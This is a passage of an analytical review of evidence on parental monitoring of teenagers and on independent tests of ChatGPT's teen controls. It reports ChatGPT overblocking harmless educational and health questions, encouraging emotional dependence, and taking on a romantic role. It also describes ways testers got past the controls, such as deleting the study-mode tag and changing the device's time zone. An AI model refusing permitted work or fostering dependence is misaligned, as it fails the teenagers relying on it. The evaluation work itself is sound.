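Participants then imagined being Robby or Tracy and rated statements from 1 (fully disagree) to 7 (fully agree). Three statements measured concealment, such as feeling they had to pretend to use AppMe less than they did. Five measured reactance, such as wanting to resist attempts to influence them. One measured whether they would feel that their mother didn't trust them to use technology responsibly, and the researchers reversed its scores so that a higher score meant feeling more trusted.

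The table gives the difference between each group and the average of all four, in points on the seven-point scale. The neutral figures follow from the other three, because the four differences add up to zero.

| How the mother presents the rule | Would hide app use | Would want to resist | Would feel trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens punishment | +0.10 | +0.15 | −0.18 |
| Uses guilt | +0.13 | +0.16 | −0.09 |
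| Simply imposes the rule | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Explains, listens and offers choice | −0.23 | −0.26 | +0.21 |

Weinstein and Przybylski concluded that autonomy support reduced how much teenagers expected to hide, compared with the neutral version, and that threats and guilt did not significantly increase it. The result for threats and guilt goes against the common belief that harshness makes teenagers hide more.

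The first half is less certain than it looks. The researchers present their figures as comparisons with the neutral group, but their coding compares each group with the overall average, and the published standard errors fit this reading. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference in hiding between the supportive and neutral mothers is still 0.23 points, but the margin of error is about 0.28, so the difference could be zero. The differences between the supportive mother and those who used threats (0.33) or guilt (0.36) are more certain. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that explaining a rule works better than threatening or shaming, but only weak evidence that it works better than simply stating the rule.

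#### From annoyance to hiding

The researchers also tested whether reactance and trust explained the results. For the supportive mother, the two accounted for nearly all of the 0.23-point reduction in hiding. About 0.12 points came from weaker reactance alone, and another 0.09 came from participants feeling more trusted and therefore less rebellious. Feeling trusted accounted for only 0.02 on its own.

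Guilt and threats seemed to increase hiding through different feelings. Participants who read about guilt felt more rebellious, which went with more hiding. Those who read about threats felt less trusted, which went with slightly more hiding. But participants rated trust, rebelliousness and hiding at the same time, so it is an assumption that the feelings came first. Someone who had already decided to hide the app might have reported feeling rebellious to match.

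Participants who described their own mothers as more supportive expected to hide slightly less, whichever story they read. The researchers found no sign that the effect of the story depended on what participants were used to at home. If that holds in real families, a parent who has made threats in the past could still benefit from explaining the next rule.

Real families may react differently, though. Participants responded to an invented mother and predicted their own behaviour, and people often don't do what they say they intend to do. The story also described only one sympathetic conversation, not repeated arguments about the same app. Results for the two other outcomes in the registered plan mostly pointed the same way, but some were not statistically significant.

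The experiment also had no version in which the mother didn't restrict the app, so it can't show whether restrictions themselves make teenagers hide things. Across the four groups, participants' average rating for feeling trusted was 3.2 out of 7. This is below the midpoint and may mean that any restriction feels like a sign of distrust, however kindly a parent presents it.

### What children write about monitoring apps

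Children who review parental control apps are far more hostile than the teenagers in the experiment. In *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues collected 29,272 Google Play reviews of 66 online safety apps in August 2016. They searched for phrases such as "my parents" and found 736 reviews by children, covering 37 apps. Of the children's reviews, 76% gave one star and 14% gave five. They averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.7 for the other reviews, most of them presumably by parents.

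Children complained that the app was too restrictive in 35% of the 581 reviews with one or two stars, and that it invaded their privacy in 23%. Another 14% of these reviews were about bad parenting or a lack of communication, for instance parents installing the app instead of talking to their children, and the same share were about faults and poor design. The most common reason children gave for liking the apps was that they helped to control unhealthy habits (23%), while 17% said the apps kept them or others safe and 12% valued being able to negotiate or having more freedom.

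These reviewers are a skewed sample because, as the researchers note, online reviews tend to come from people with extreme opinions. Children who barely notice the app have little reason to write about it, and those who don't know it's installed can't review it. Angry children may also give one star out of revenge. The reviewers ranged in age from 8 to 19, and a single app, Screen Time Companion, received 29% of the reviews.

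The 76% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many monitored teenagers object. The reasons given in the reviews are more informative, because they show that children who dislike the apps resent being blocked as well as watched. The reviews can't show whether any child went on to tell a parent less.

### Which practices feel controlling

A survey of ordinary families, *Autonomy vs. control* (Young and Tully, 2022), had less alarming results. It questioned 356 American parents in 2017, each with one child aged 11 to 17. Parents reported how often they monitored their child's phone and internet use, talked about it, limited it or took devices away as punishment. The children rated how controlling and how supportive of their autonomy their parents were in general. Having parents report the practices matters because a teenager's anger at their parents could otherwise have affected both measures.

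Monitoring included checking websites, tracking the child's location and reading messages. For each step up in monitoring on a four-step scale from "never" to "frequently", children rated their parents 0.23 points more controlling on a seven-point scale. The increase was almost the same for taking devices away (0.22), but time limits had no such relationship. Children whose parents talked to them more about online behaviour saw their parents as more supportive, and those whose parents took devices away as punishment saw them as less supportive.

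Monitoring was slightly positively associated with children seeing their parents as supportive of their autonomy, though the association could have arisen by chance. Some parents may check a phone openly and explain why, while others do it as a punishment, and the survey could not distinguish between the two.

The researchers also asked children why it might be hard to tell their parents about bad experiences online. Children expected more trouble from such conversations if they saw their parents as controlling or if their parents used punishment, but monitoring had no significant relationship with these expectations. However, one of the three reasons listed was fear of losing a phone or computer, so children whose parents confiscate phones would naturally score higher. Even so, that fear is a plausible reason for silence. A girl who lost her phone for a week the last time she reported something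 has good reason not to mention a disturbing chatbot conversation.

The result for limits applies only to mild ones, because Young and Tully asked about limits on hours online and phones at the dinner table. They suggest that restrictions on particular apps or content may feel more controlling. Quiet hours on ChatGPT resemble the limits in the survey, but a strict content filter doesn't. Reverse causation could also explain part of the link between monitoring and feeling controlled.

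When parents talk with teenagers about the internet, it may reduce hiding mainly by improving their relationship. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Parental Mediation and Adolescent Problematic Internet Use*, surveyed 539 pupils at two schools in eastern China. Pupils whose parents gave them more help and guidance online got on better with their parents, and those who got on better were less likely to hide their internet use (closing the browser when a parent walked in, for example). Hiding correlated strongly (0.55) with problematic internet use. But pupils with a serious problem have more to hide, so this one-off survey is not evidence that greater openness would cure it.

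### When monitoring seems to help

Some of the better studies suggest that rules do protect teenagers. Kapetanovic and colleagues surveyed 1,515 Swedish adolescents once a year for three years, from an average age of 13. Like the Dutch and Chinese teams that studied privacy, they compared each family with what was usual for that family. When parents set more rules than usual, for instance about staying out on a weekday evening, adolescents committed fewer offences a year later than would otherwise be expected.

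The same study also found that parents' questions and adolescents' disclosure predicted each other within families, so asking and telling seemed to reinforce each other. This counts against the fear that asking questions makes teenagers withdraw. When parents asked more, they also later set fewer rules, perhaps because parents who hear more from their children feel less need to control them.

However, the result for rules depends on a small number of adolescents, since most reported no offences. A third of the participants had dropped out by the last survey, and they had been slightly more delinquent than those who stayed. An earlier study that also compared each family with itself over time found no later effect of rules on delinquency. Other Dutch researchers looked at changes in parenting and offending that happened at the same time, and disagreed about whether stricter parenting went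 with fewer offences or more.

Monitoring may also matter more for some teenagers than for others. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe an American study by Laird and colleagues (2010) in which mothers' questions were linked to falling delinquency among young adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised and among those who doubted that their parents had a right to ask. These adolescents probably volunteer little, so their mothers may learn something important only by asking.

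Two studies that Young and Tully cite do not fit a simple rule that control drives teenagers into secrecy. In a 2020 study by Caivano and colleagues, parents who restricted media use more had a more accurate idea of their children's experiences of cyberbullying. In a study by Dolev-Cohen and Ricon (2020), adolescents who felt less parental control did more sexting.

Other evidence that monitoring protects teenagers is weaker than it appears, because many researchers continued to measure monitoring by how much parents knew. If teenagers whose parents know where they are get into less trouble, the reason may be that those teenagers are more open with their parents. The studies of rules and questions above also looked at theft, fighting, bullying and sexting, whereas chatbot alerts mostly concern self-harm. A curfew that gives a 14-year-old fewer chances to shoplift may not help one who is thinking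 about suicide in her bedroom.

### Openness, age and legitimacy

These results conflict less if teenagers' reactions to a control depend on how they see it. One boy may see a curfew as normal and another may take it as an insult. Selçuk and colleagues note that adolescents tell their parents more in response to questions when they don't find the questions intrusive, or when they accept their parents' authority to ask.

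Openness about monitoring probably helps. A teenager who knows what her parents can see can decide what to share, but if she discovers hidden software, she learns that her parents deceived her. Young and Tully suggest that secret or punitive monitoring may damage communication and that monitoring with a clear explanation could feel supportive. None of the studies above compared open with secret monitoring, though, so the benefit of openness is an inference. Chatbot controls are fairly open compared with older monitoring apps, since teenagers must agree to the link on ChatGPT and can see Meta AI's topic list.

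Parents can also undo the benefit of openness by reacting badly to what they hear. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall cite Swedish research suggesting that anger does not help when adolescents admit to misbehaving. A topic list could cause the same problem even when the teenager has admitted nothing. If a father sees "Health and Well-being" on the list and demands an explanation, his son may use a different chatbot next time.

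Selçuk and colleagues note that adolescents generally tell their parents less between 13 and 16, but Young and Tully found no sign that feeling controlled made older children more reluctant to talk than younger ones. In a Swedish study of friendships, rules seemed to work better with older adolescents. Those with more rules chose less delinquent friends, while younger adolescents with more rules chose more delinquent ones. In the meta-analyses, by contrast, restriction had less favourable results among older teenagers, but those dealt with media use.

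Whether a rule seems legitimate to a teenager may matter more than the teenager's age. American research by Smetana and colleagues suggests that adolescents resist when parents try to regulate what adolescents consider personal. Adolescents also say they are willing to tell their parents about things they consider their parents' business. Ideas of what is personal differ between cultures. In a Turkish study that Selçuk and colleagues cite, adolescents considered their parents' questions and rules highly legitimate and did not see them as intrusive. In the Netherlands and Sweden, adolescents whose parents asked more questions or set more rules tended to feel more invaded or overcontrolled.

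Unwelcome questions can still keep teenagers out of trouble, so legitimacy doesn't explain everything. In Laird's study, mothers' questions seemed to help most when adolescents doubted their parents' right to ask.

Teenagers are likely to see some chatbot controls as more legitimate than others. Many would probably accept that a parent should hear about a suicide risk, although an actual alert might still damage trust. A weekly list showing that a 16-year-old has asked about relationships is harder to justify as protection, and a teenager who resents it may confide less in both the chatbot and the parent. Parents who supervise Meta AI could explain that they want the alerts for emergencies and agree not to open the topic list unless they have a specific worry. That would give the teenager a reason for the control and some privacy, as autonomy support requires, but it would work only if the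 parents kept to the agreement.

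## Do chatbot controls do what parents are told they do?

ChatGPT's content filters mostly work as OpenAI tells parents they do, but its alerts, age prediction and study settings do less than many parents would expect. The evidence comes mainly from two sets of tests in which adults posed as minors. Both covered only ChatGPT, and neither can show whether the controls make real teenagers safer.

The larger set is in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT in July and early August. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, testers repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts until late September. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half of them before the launch. Most accounts gave the user's age as 13 to 17.

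The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of its five ratings, and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the safety features work. It acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the before and after rounds, so differences between them may not come from the new teenage settings.

### Alerts that didn't arrive

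To find out what triggers an alert, testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent account. They posed as one of four girls: a 14-year-old planning suicide, a 13-year-old who cut herself, a 17-year-old who was restricting food and a 16-year-old who made herself vomit. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures. The parent accounts received no alerts.

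OpenAI's head of youth and families said before the launch that the company aims to notify parents within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

Testers did receive four alerts during the weeks of broader testing, on two other accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent from the account | 990 | 450 |
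| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need crisis help | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

OpenAI sent two alerts for 251 serious prompts, but not every prompt should have triggered one. A parent wouldn't want a separate message for every sentence, and many of the prompts were about conditions that OpenAI's alerts don't cover, such as psychosis. The alerts also came faster than in Common Sense Media's November 2025 tests, when some took from 24 to more than 48 hours and others never came. But the two new alerts didn't include the time of the conversation, and OpenAI didn't send another when the testers went on discussing suicide and eating disorders.

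The institute concluded that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, not on how serious any one conversation is. If so, a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time after a year of using ChatGPT for homework is no better protected than the testers were on their new accounts.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports a different explanation from OpenAI, which said that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours OpenAI says are necessary, and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion but doesn't say how many accounts were in each group. OpenAI's explanation fails for any account that had been linked long enough, but if there were only two of these, the test is much weaker than it looks.

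Account history may not explain the difference either, because the accounts that produced alerts were also on a paid plan, while the new ones were free. At least some had also been linked for much longer. One alert is dated 28 August, three days after the second round began, so that account could have had weeks of history only if it was already in use. The tests show that someone can talk explicitly about suicide on a newly linked account without triggering an alert, but they don't show why.

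OpenAI's defence means that a mother who links the accounts because she is frightened about her daughter one night may get no alerts that night. OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft. Alerts about eating disorders, one of the features in the August announcement, didn't start until 10 September. On one linked account, ChatGPT told a tester that it wouldn't contact her parents, even though alerts were switched on.

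### Help inside the conversation

Teenagers without a linked parent depend entirely on the chatbot's replies. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then checked whether ChatGPT offered one in its replies to a 13-year-old's account.

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
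|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, is based on the 74% figure. ChatGPT had missed only about six fewer of the 201 prompts before the launch. Hotline referrals fell more, by about 20 prompts.

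When ChatGPT missed a referral, it still usually told the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. After the launch, 26% of replies contained no crisis resource but only 6% failed to suggest a trusted adult, so at least three-quarters of the replies that missed a referral must have included that advice. It is some help to a teenager with a supportive relative, but very little to one who has just written that her father frightens her.

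The averages combine topics with very different results. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression, from 64% to 32% on psychosis, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but it rose from 4% to 58% on drugs and alcohol. The share of replies on suicide and self-harm that offered any resource stayed at 88%. The institute requires 95% for the most severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis and mania.

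The institute's clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound, and in places better than in July. But before the launch, nearly every reply to a crisis prompt contained at least one question, often a check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. Replies were also about half as long but harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. ChatGPT interrupted one conversation about psychosis to have the tester choose which of two answers they preferred.

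OpenAI responds that its own, much larger data show more hotline information reaching users under 18 over the same period, according to Fried. Both findings could be true. The number of hotline messages can rise because more teenagers use ChatGPT, or because they talk about suicide more often, even as the share of crises in which ChatGPT gives hotline information falls. OpenAI would have to publish that share to settle the matter.

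### What held up

ChatGPT generally refused to give testers methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it refused every romantic or sexual roleplay they explicitly requested. It wouldn't give a tester posing as a 13-year-old a minimum number of calories or help her hide her behaviour from her mother. The hotline numbers it gave were current.

ChatGPT handled violent roleplay less consistently, sometimes saying it wouldn't act out a scene and then doing so. It also played a boyfriend or girlfriend when the testers' questions implied a relationship without asking for one.

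OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT wouldn't imply that it has feelings or encourage emotional dependence. The institute sent it 168 prompts about friendship, growing up and the chatbot itself from accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and found the replies mostly unchanged since July. When a tester told ChatGPT that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." When testers described a risky relationship with another person, it reliably suggested an adult who could help.

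### Study hours, quiet hours and breaks

The study hours that parents set are easy to bypass. During those hours, ChatGPT adds a short tag to the teenager's messages that turns on study mode. Testers deleted the tag once in each chat, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. Even in study mode, a "Show me the answer" button appeared in 43% of replies to the 13-year-old's account, which had study hours on, and in 90% of replies to the 17-year-old's.

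With study mode off, ChatGPT usually reminded testers that the mode was available, but then did the homework in all 80 attempts. Before study mode launched, it did the homework in about 80% of attempts.

OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately lets teenagers leave study mode, a decision it made after consulting education experts and teenagers. Its help page accurately describes the setting as controlling when new chats *start* in study mode. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the setting is for. A parent who reads the help page closely will know that study hours only encourage a teenager to use study mode, but one who knows only the name may think they prevent copying answers.

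Quiet hours came closer to working as described. ChatGPT shut down completely for the scheduled period, and testers found no way around this inside the app, but they could get back in by changing the device's time zone.

Break reminders were rare. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with nearly 400 prompts spread over several chats. OpenAI found that nearly half of reminders are soon followed by a break, but teenagers who open a new chat for each question may never see one.

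### Age prediction

The institute also tested whether age prediction identifies teenagers who register as adults, using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts across more than 160 chats, on puberty, middle-school homework, summer camps and needing a lift from their parents. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts was switched to the teenage version.

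OpenAI says it deliberately relies on several signals to predict a user's age, which can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, it says, users get some extra protection, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. The seven-day test shows that a child can spend a week on an adult account, telling ChatGPT her age, without getting the full protections. It was too short to show whether the system would still have failed on day 14.

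Nobody outside OpenAI can say how often its age prediction works. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, told Engadget that the company hasn't published what share of teenagers the system misses or what share of adults it wrongly treats as teenagers.

### How independent is the assessment?

The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it tests, and says it has complete editorial independence. OpenAI helps fund Common Sense Media, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The two organisations announced in January 2026 that they were working together on a youth AI safety measure.

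Money from OpenAI would give the institute a reason to be lenient, and it wasn't lenient. But Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter laws on children's use of AI, and a damning result helps that campaign. The counts of alerts and referrals are more useful than the overall rating, which depends on how severe the institute considers each harm. Some of the counts also involve judgement, and the institute didn't calculate how often its raters agreed.

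### An earlier test, from Texas

Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues tested an earlier version of the controls in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, which dates from January 2026, seven months before ChatGPT for Teens. An AI model wrote prompts in a child's voice on seven kinds of risk. Trained adults then entered these into ChatGPT through a child's account with parental controls on, and monitored the linked parent's inbox. The researchers calculated four rates.

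| Rate | Number on top | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Sessions that led to an alert to the parent | All sessions |
| Leak-through | Sessions with an inappropriate reply | All sessions |
| Overblocking | Harmless educational prompts that ChatGPT refused or heavily restricted | All harmless educational prompts |
| Visible intervention | Sessions in which the child saw a warning or a safer version of the answer | All sessions |

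For example, if 10 of 200 sessions led to an alert, the notification rate would be 5%. Low leak-through and overblocking rates are good, but a high notification rate isn't necessarily good, because parents don't need to hear about every clumsy question.

| Subject | Alerts to parent | Inappropriate replies | Visible warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Sometimes; the highest rate | Almost none | Frequent |
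| Pornography | Sometimes | Few | Frequent, with gaps |
| Health advice | Sometimes | Few | Occasional |
| Invasion of privacy | None | Almost none | Uncommon |
| Fraud | None | Almost none | Uncommon |
| Hate speech | None | Almost none | Uncommon |
| Malware | None | Almost none | Uncommon |

ChatGPT gave fewer inappropriate replies than two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Its inappropriate replies were mostly mild, such as suggestive passages without explicit words, or medical information without the cautions a child would need.

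The table describes rates in words because Ersoz and colleagues give exact figures in their text only for the four zeros. They also don't say how many sessions they ran on each subject, so even a zero is hard to interpret. With no alerts in 20 sessions, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, while no alerts in 300 would put it below about 1%.

The zeros for fraud, malware and hate speech also reflect a limit of the design rather than a malfunction, since OpenAI doesn't list these among the dangers for which it offers alerts. But a parent could still miss serious trouble, because the linked account won't alert them if their 14-year-old is being talked into sending money to a stranger.

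No children took part, and no specialist in child development checked whether the prompts sounded like a real child's. Some imitated children aged 10 to 12, who are too young to use ChatGPT under its rules. A version of ChatGPT judged whether each reply was inappropriate, and it might miss the same problems as the chatbot it was judging. People reviewed every reply it marked as harmful, but only a tenth of those it passed.

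### What overblocking costs

Ersoz and colleagues found that ChatGPT often refused harmless requests close to a sensitive subject, such as help with anatomy homework, historical analysis that quoted racial slurs, and advice on how not to get hacked. It was most likely to refuse when a request contained a suspicious word, even if the purpose was obviously educational.

A history pupil may end up with a thin essay on segregation. The consequences are more serious for a 15-year-old who wants to know whether a missed period means she is pregnant, or whether a condom that tore still protected her. She may need the answer urgently, and she may have chosen the chatbot to avoid asking anyone she knows. If ChatGPT refuses, she can try a friend or a chatbot with weaker safeguards, or she can wait. Her parents won't find out, because OpenAI doesn't tell them about refusals. On Meta AI, they may see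 the topic even if she got no answer, so she could also lose her privacy.

A filter can protect teenagers without refusing to answer. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes more cautious replies, and a cautious reply can still explain how emergency contraception works. The institute's testers found the advice on puberty, coming out and family conflict generally suitable for the age group, which suggests that ChatGPT for Teens can discuss these topics sensibly. But the institute didn't count refusals of harmless questions, so it's unknown whether overblocking has become rarer since January.

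A cautious chatbot can also give too many warnings. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the experts thought none of them needed one. Teenagers who see a hotline number whenever they mention trouble concentrating may stop noticing it.

The institute detected no difference in language, complexity or subject matter between replies to 13-year-olds and replies to 17-year-olds. A single standard for all teenagers will be too strict for some 17-year-olds, too loose for some 13-year-olds, or both.

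### Other tests and other chatbots

The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, tested ChatGPT's parental controls in November 2025 using a simulated teenager's account. Zhu's summary in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* lists problems with age checks, delayed enforcement, risky content and purchases inside the chat. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026) quotes the testers as calling the protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content". OpenAI has since made many changes, including introducing age prediction. It has also joined FOSI, according to the institute's *The Family Online Safety Institute Welcomes OpenAI as Newest Member*, which could create a conflict of interest if FOSI tests ChatGPT again.

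Tests of other chatbots provide more evidence about their replies than about their parental controls. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* rated that chatbot an unacceptable risk and found that it regularly failed teenagers in crisis. However, Meta AI had no parental controls when it was tested, so the results can't show whether the topic summaries and alerts that Meta introduced in 2026 are accurate. Google's Gemini received a "High Risk" rating with its protections for teenagers on, according to Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute*.

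Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford mental health laboratory ran a broader test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude in November 2025. They found that all four handled explicit talk of suicide better than before but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions. These failures also limit alerts, because a company can't warn parents about a problem its software doesn't detect.

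Faster alerts are possible, at least in smaller products. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that when testers made similar disclosures in AI mental health apps for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes.

### When a control fails unseen

Some failures are easy for a parent to spot. If quiet hours stop working, a parent may see a light under the bedroom door at midnight. But a parent sees nothing unusual when an alert fails to arrive or when ChatGPT treats a teenager's account as an adult's. In the age tests, a parent watching the tester would have seen ChatGPT address her as a 13-year-old and might reasonably have assumed that the protections were on.

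How much a parent should be reassured by getting no alert depends on what share of crises the alerts catch. This example assumes that 50 of 1,000 teenagers with linked accounts discuss suicide with ChatGPT this year, and it ignores false alarms. The two catch rates below are invented.

| | Alerts catch 90% | Alerts catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Families that get an alert | 45 | 10 |
| Families that hear nothing | 955 | 990 |
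| Teenagers in crisis among those families | 5 | 40 |
| Risk in a family that hears nothing | 0.5% | 4% |

Each family starts with a 5% risk before turning on the alerts. A year without an alert lowers that risk to 0.5% if the family has the better system, but barely lowers it if they have the worse one. A parent who mistakes the worse system for the better one will underestimate the risk about eightfold.

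That mistake does harm only if the parent then acts differently, such as by asking fewer questions or putting off a conversation about a daughter who has stopped eating lunch. In August, before the institute had tested the new version, Torney and Radesky warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that slow or unreliable alerts could give parents "a false sense of safety". Neither set of tests included parents, so we don't yet know whether this happens with ChatGPT, but it's plausible given how much the parents in Tutor's survey trusted their leaky web filters.

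## What happens when an alert reaches a parent?

In one survey of parents who used a monitoring app, most of those who got a worrying alert talked to their child about it, and most thought the relationship improved. The survey did not cover chatbot alerts, and the researchers did not ask the teenagers. Many alerts will also be false alarms, because few teenagers are in serious danger and even a good detector sometimes flags those who are not. Some teenagers are in danger from the parent who gets the alert.

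### What parents did next

*Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 American parents who subscribed to MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's text messages, browsing and social media and alerts the parent to signs of suicide risk. The children were 14 on average. Of the parents, 32% first learned of a possible risk of suicide or self-harm from the alert.

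Burke and colleagues cite research in which 35% to 43% of young people who had harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts had never told their parents, which is a strong argument for alerts. Teenagers usually depend on a parent to find treatment, take them there and pay for it. About 70% of parents in the survey opened the alert within five minutes.

Burke and colleagues report that parents most commonly told their child they loved them, asked questions to learn more, acknowledged the child's feelings, helped them cope and talked about mental health. Few punished the child, ignored the alert or called emergency services.

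| What the parent did | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Asked directly about suicidal thoughts | 76% |
| Asked directly about self-harm | 74% |
| Limited the time the child spent alone | Nearly half |
| Looked for dangerous items at home or locked them away | About a third |
| Limited the child's phone or other device | Nearly a third |
| Limited time with friends | Just under 10% |

Some of these steps have good support. Locking away dangerous items reduces the risk of suicide, and asking a child about suicide does not put the idea in their head, though many people fear it will. Limiting phone use is harder to judge. It might protect a boy whose classmates are bullying him online, but a girl who loses her phone after writing that she feels hopeless may see this as punishment and say nothing next time. Burke and colleagues raise the same concern.

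Most of the parents (62%) said the alert had improved their overall relationship with the child, 35% saw no change and 3% said the relationship had got worse. But about a quarter thought the alert had damaged the child's trust in them. Both can happen in the same family, for example when a mother feels closer to her son after a long talk but he resents that an app was reading his messages.

These figures probably make the alerts look better than they are. The researchers excluded parents who felt no concern after reading the alert, because they wanted to study reactions to a risk that seemed real. This removed 73 of the 290 parents who had completed most of the survey, and a screening question had already excluded others. The results therefore provide little evidence about false alarms. For example, the data may leave out a father who confronted his daughter and then realised she had been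 quoting a song.

No teenagers took part, so the figure for damaged trust is based on parents' guesses. Burke and colleagues note that in other research, many young people felt it had not gone well when their parents learned of their suicidal thoughts. Most parents also answered within two days of the alert, which was too early to know whether their child would confide in them the next time.

The parents were unusual too. They had chosen to pay for the app and had received an average of about 15 suicide alerts each. More than half had experienced suicidal thoughts themselves, and about three-quarters had a child who had already received mental health treatment. A parent who links a ChatGPT account mainly to set quiet hours, and gets the alerts by default, may be less prepared for one.

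The survey also didn't include similar families without alerts, so it can't show whether alerts prevent self-harm. Burke and colleagues cite studies in which teenagers with closer parental monitoring harmed themselves less or made fewer suicide attempts. But if the researchers in those studies measured monitoring by how much parents knew, as many do, the teenagers' openness with their parents could explain the link.

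### How many alerts are right?

Nobody outside MMGuardian's maker can say how accurate its alerts are, because the company keeps its method secret and no one has tested it independently. But an example with invented rates shows why false alarms are likely. Suppose that 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 1% of them are in serious danger this year. A detector that catches 80% of those in danger and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 800 teenagers who are in danger and 1,980 who are not.

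- Of the 1,000 teenagers in danger, the detector flags 800 and misses 200.
- Of the 99,000 others, it flags 1,980.
- Of the 2,780 alerts, 800 are right, or 29%.

The detector wrongly flags about 2% of safe teenagers, but there are 99 safe teenagers for every one in danger, so false alerts outnumber correct ones. If only 0.1% of teenagers were in danger, about 4% of alerts would be correct.

Companies can reduce false alarms by having people check each case before an alert goes out, as OpenAI and Meta do for self-harm. Suppose the reviewers remove 90% of the false alerts but also mistakenly remove 10% of the true ones.

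| | Detector alone | Detector and reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 800 | 720 |
| False alerts | 1,980 | 198 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 29% | 78% |
| Teenagers in danger who are missed | 200 | 280 |

The reviewers spare 1,782 families a false alarm, but 80 more teenagers in danger go unnoticed, or one for about every 22 false alarms avoided. If a false alarm means only ten awkward minutes for a family, this is a bad trade-off and the company should send more alerts. The trade-off looks better if false alarms do lasting damage. If parents reacted to false alarms the way surveyed parents reacted to alerts that worried them, roughly 600 of the 1,980 wrongly flagged teenagers would have their phone or other device restricted. The real number would probably be lower, since many parents would spot the mistake.

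Meta's policy of alerting parents even when a teenager's intent is ambiguous should produce more false alarms and fewer misses than OpenAI's stricter standard.

#### A test with adults

Real detectors can do better than the one in the example, at least on test conversations. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested the detector in Sona, a mental health chatbot for adults, on conversations that clinical experts had classified. The detector flagged all 58 conversations that contained active suicidal thoughts and 2 of 309 safe ones.

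At those rates, 61% of alerts in the example would be right before any human review. But the false alarm rate is based on only two mistakes, and its margin of error alone would put that share anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The 309 safe conversations also left out borderline cases, which are the most likely to cause mistakes.

A teenager also has many conversations a year, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flagged 2 in 309 safe conversations at random, nearly half of teenagers would trigger at least one false alarm in 100 safe conversations. In practice the mistakes would cluster around certain topics, since a chat about fractions is much less likely to set off an alert than one about a sad novel.

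Glasner and colleagues also followed what happened after alerts in a trial with 650 adults who had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Over 30 days, 172 participants triggered an alert, more often through their answers to a questionnaire than through conversation. Clinicians tried to contact these participants within 12 minutes on average, but never reached 58% of them.

The clinicians completed 71 assessments. In 42%, the person reported no recent suicidal thoughts and no past attempt. In 56%, the person was at some risk but was not having suicidal thoughts at the time, and in one assessment the person was having them. The 42% were not necessarily false alarms, because some of those people may have been unwilling to tell a stranger about suicidal thoughts or a past attempt.

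A parent can usually reach a teenager far more easily than these clinicians reached their users. That advantage disappears if the alert arrives late or not at all, as happened in tests of ChatGPT. Parents are also less able than clinicians to judge how serious the danger is. About a quarter of the parents in the MMGuardian survey did not ask directly about suicide, even after reading an alert that worried them.

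### What happened in schools

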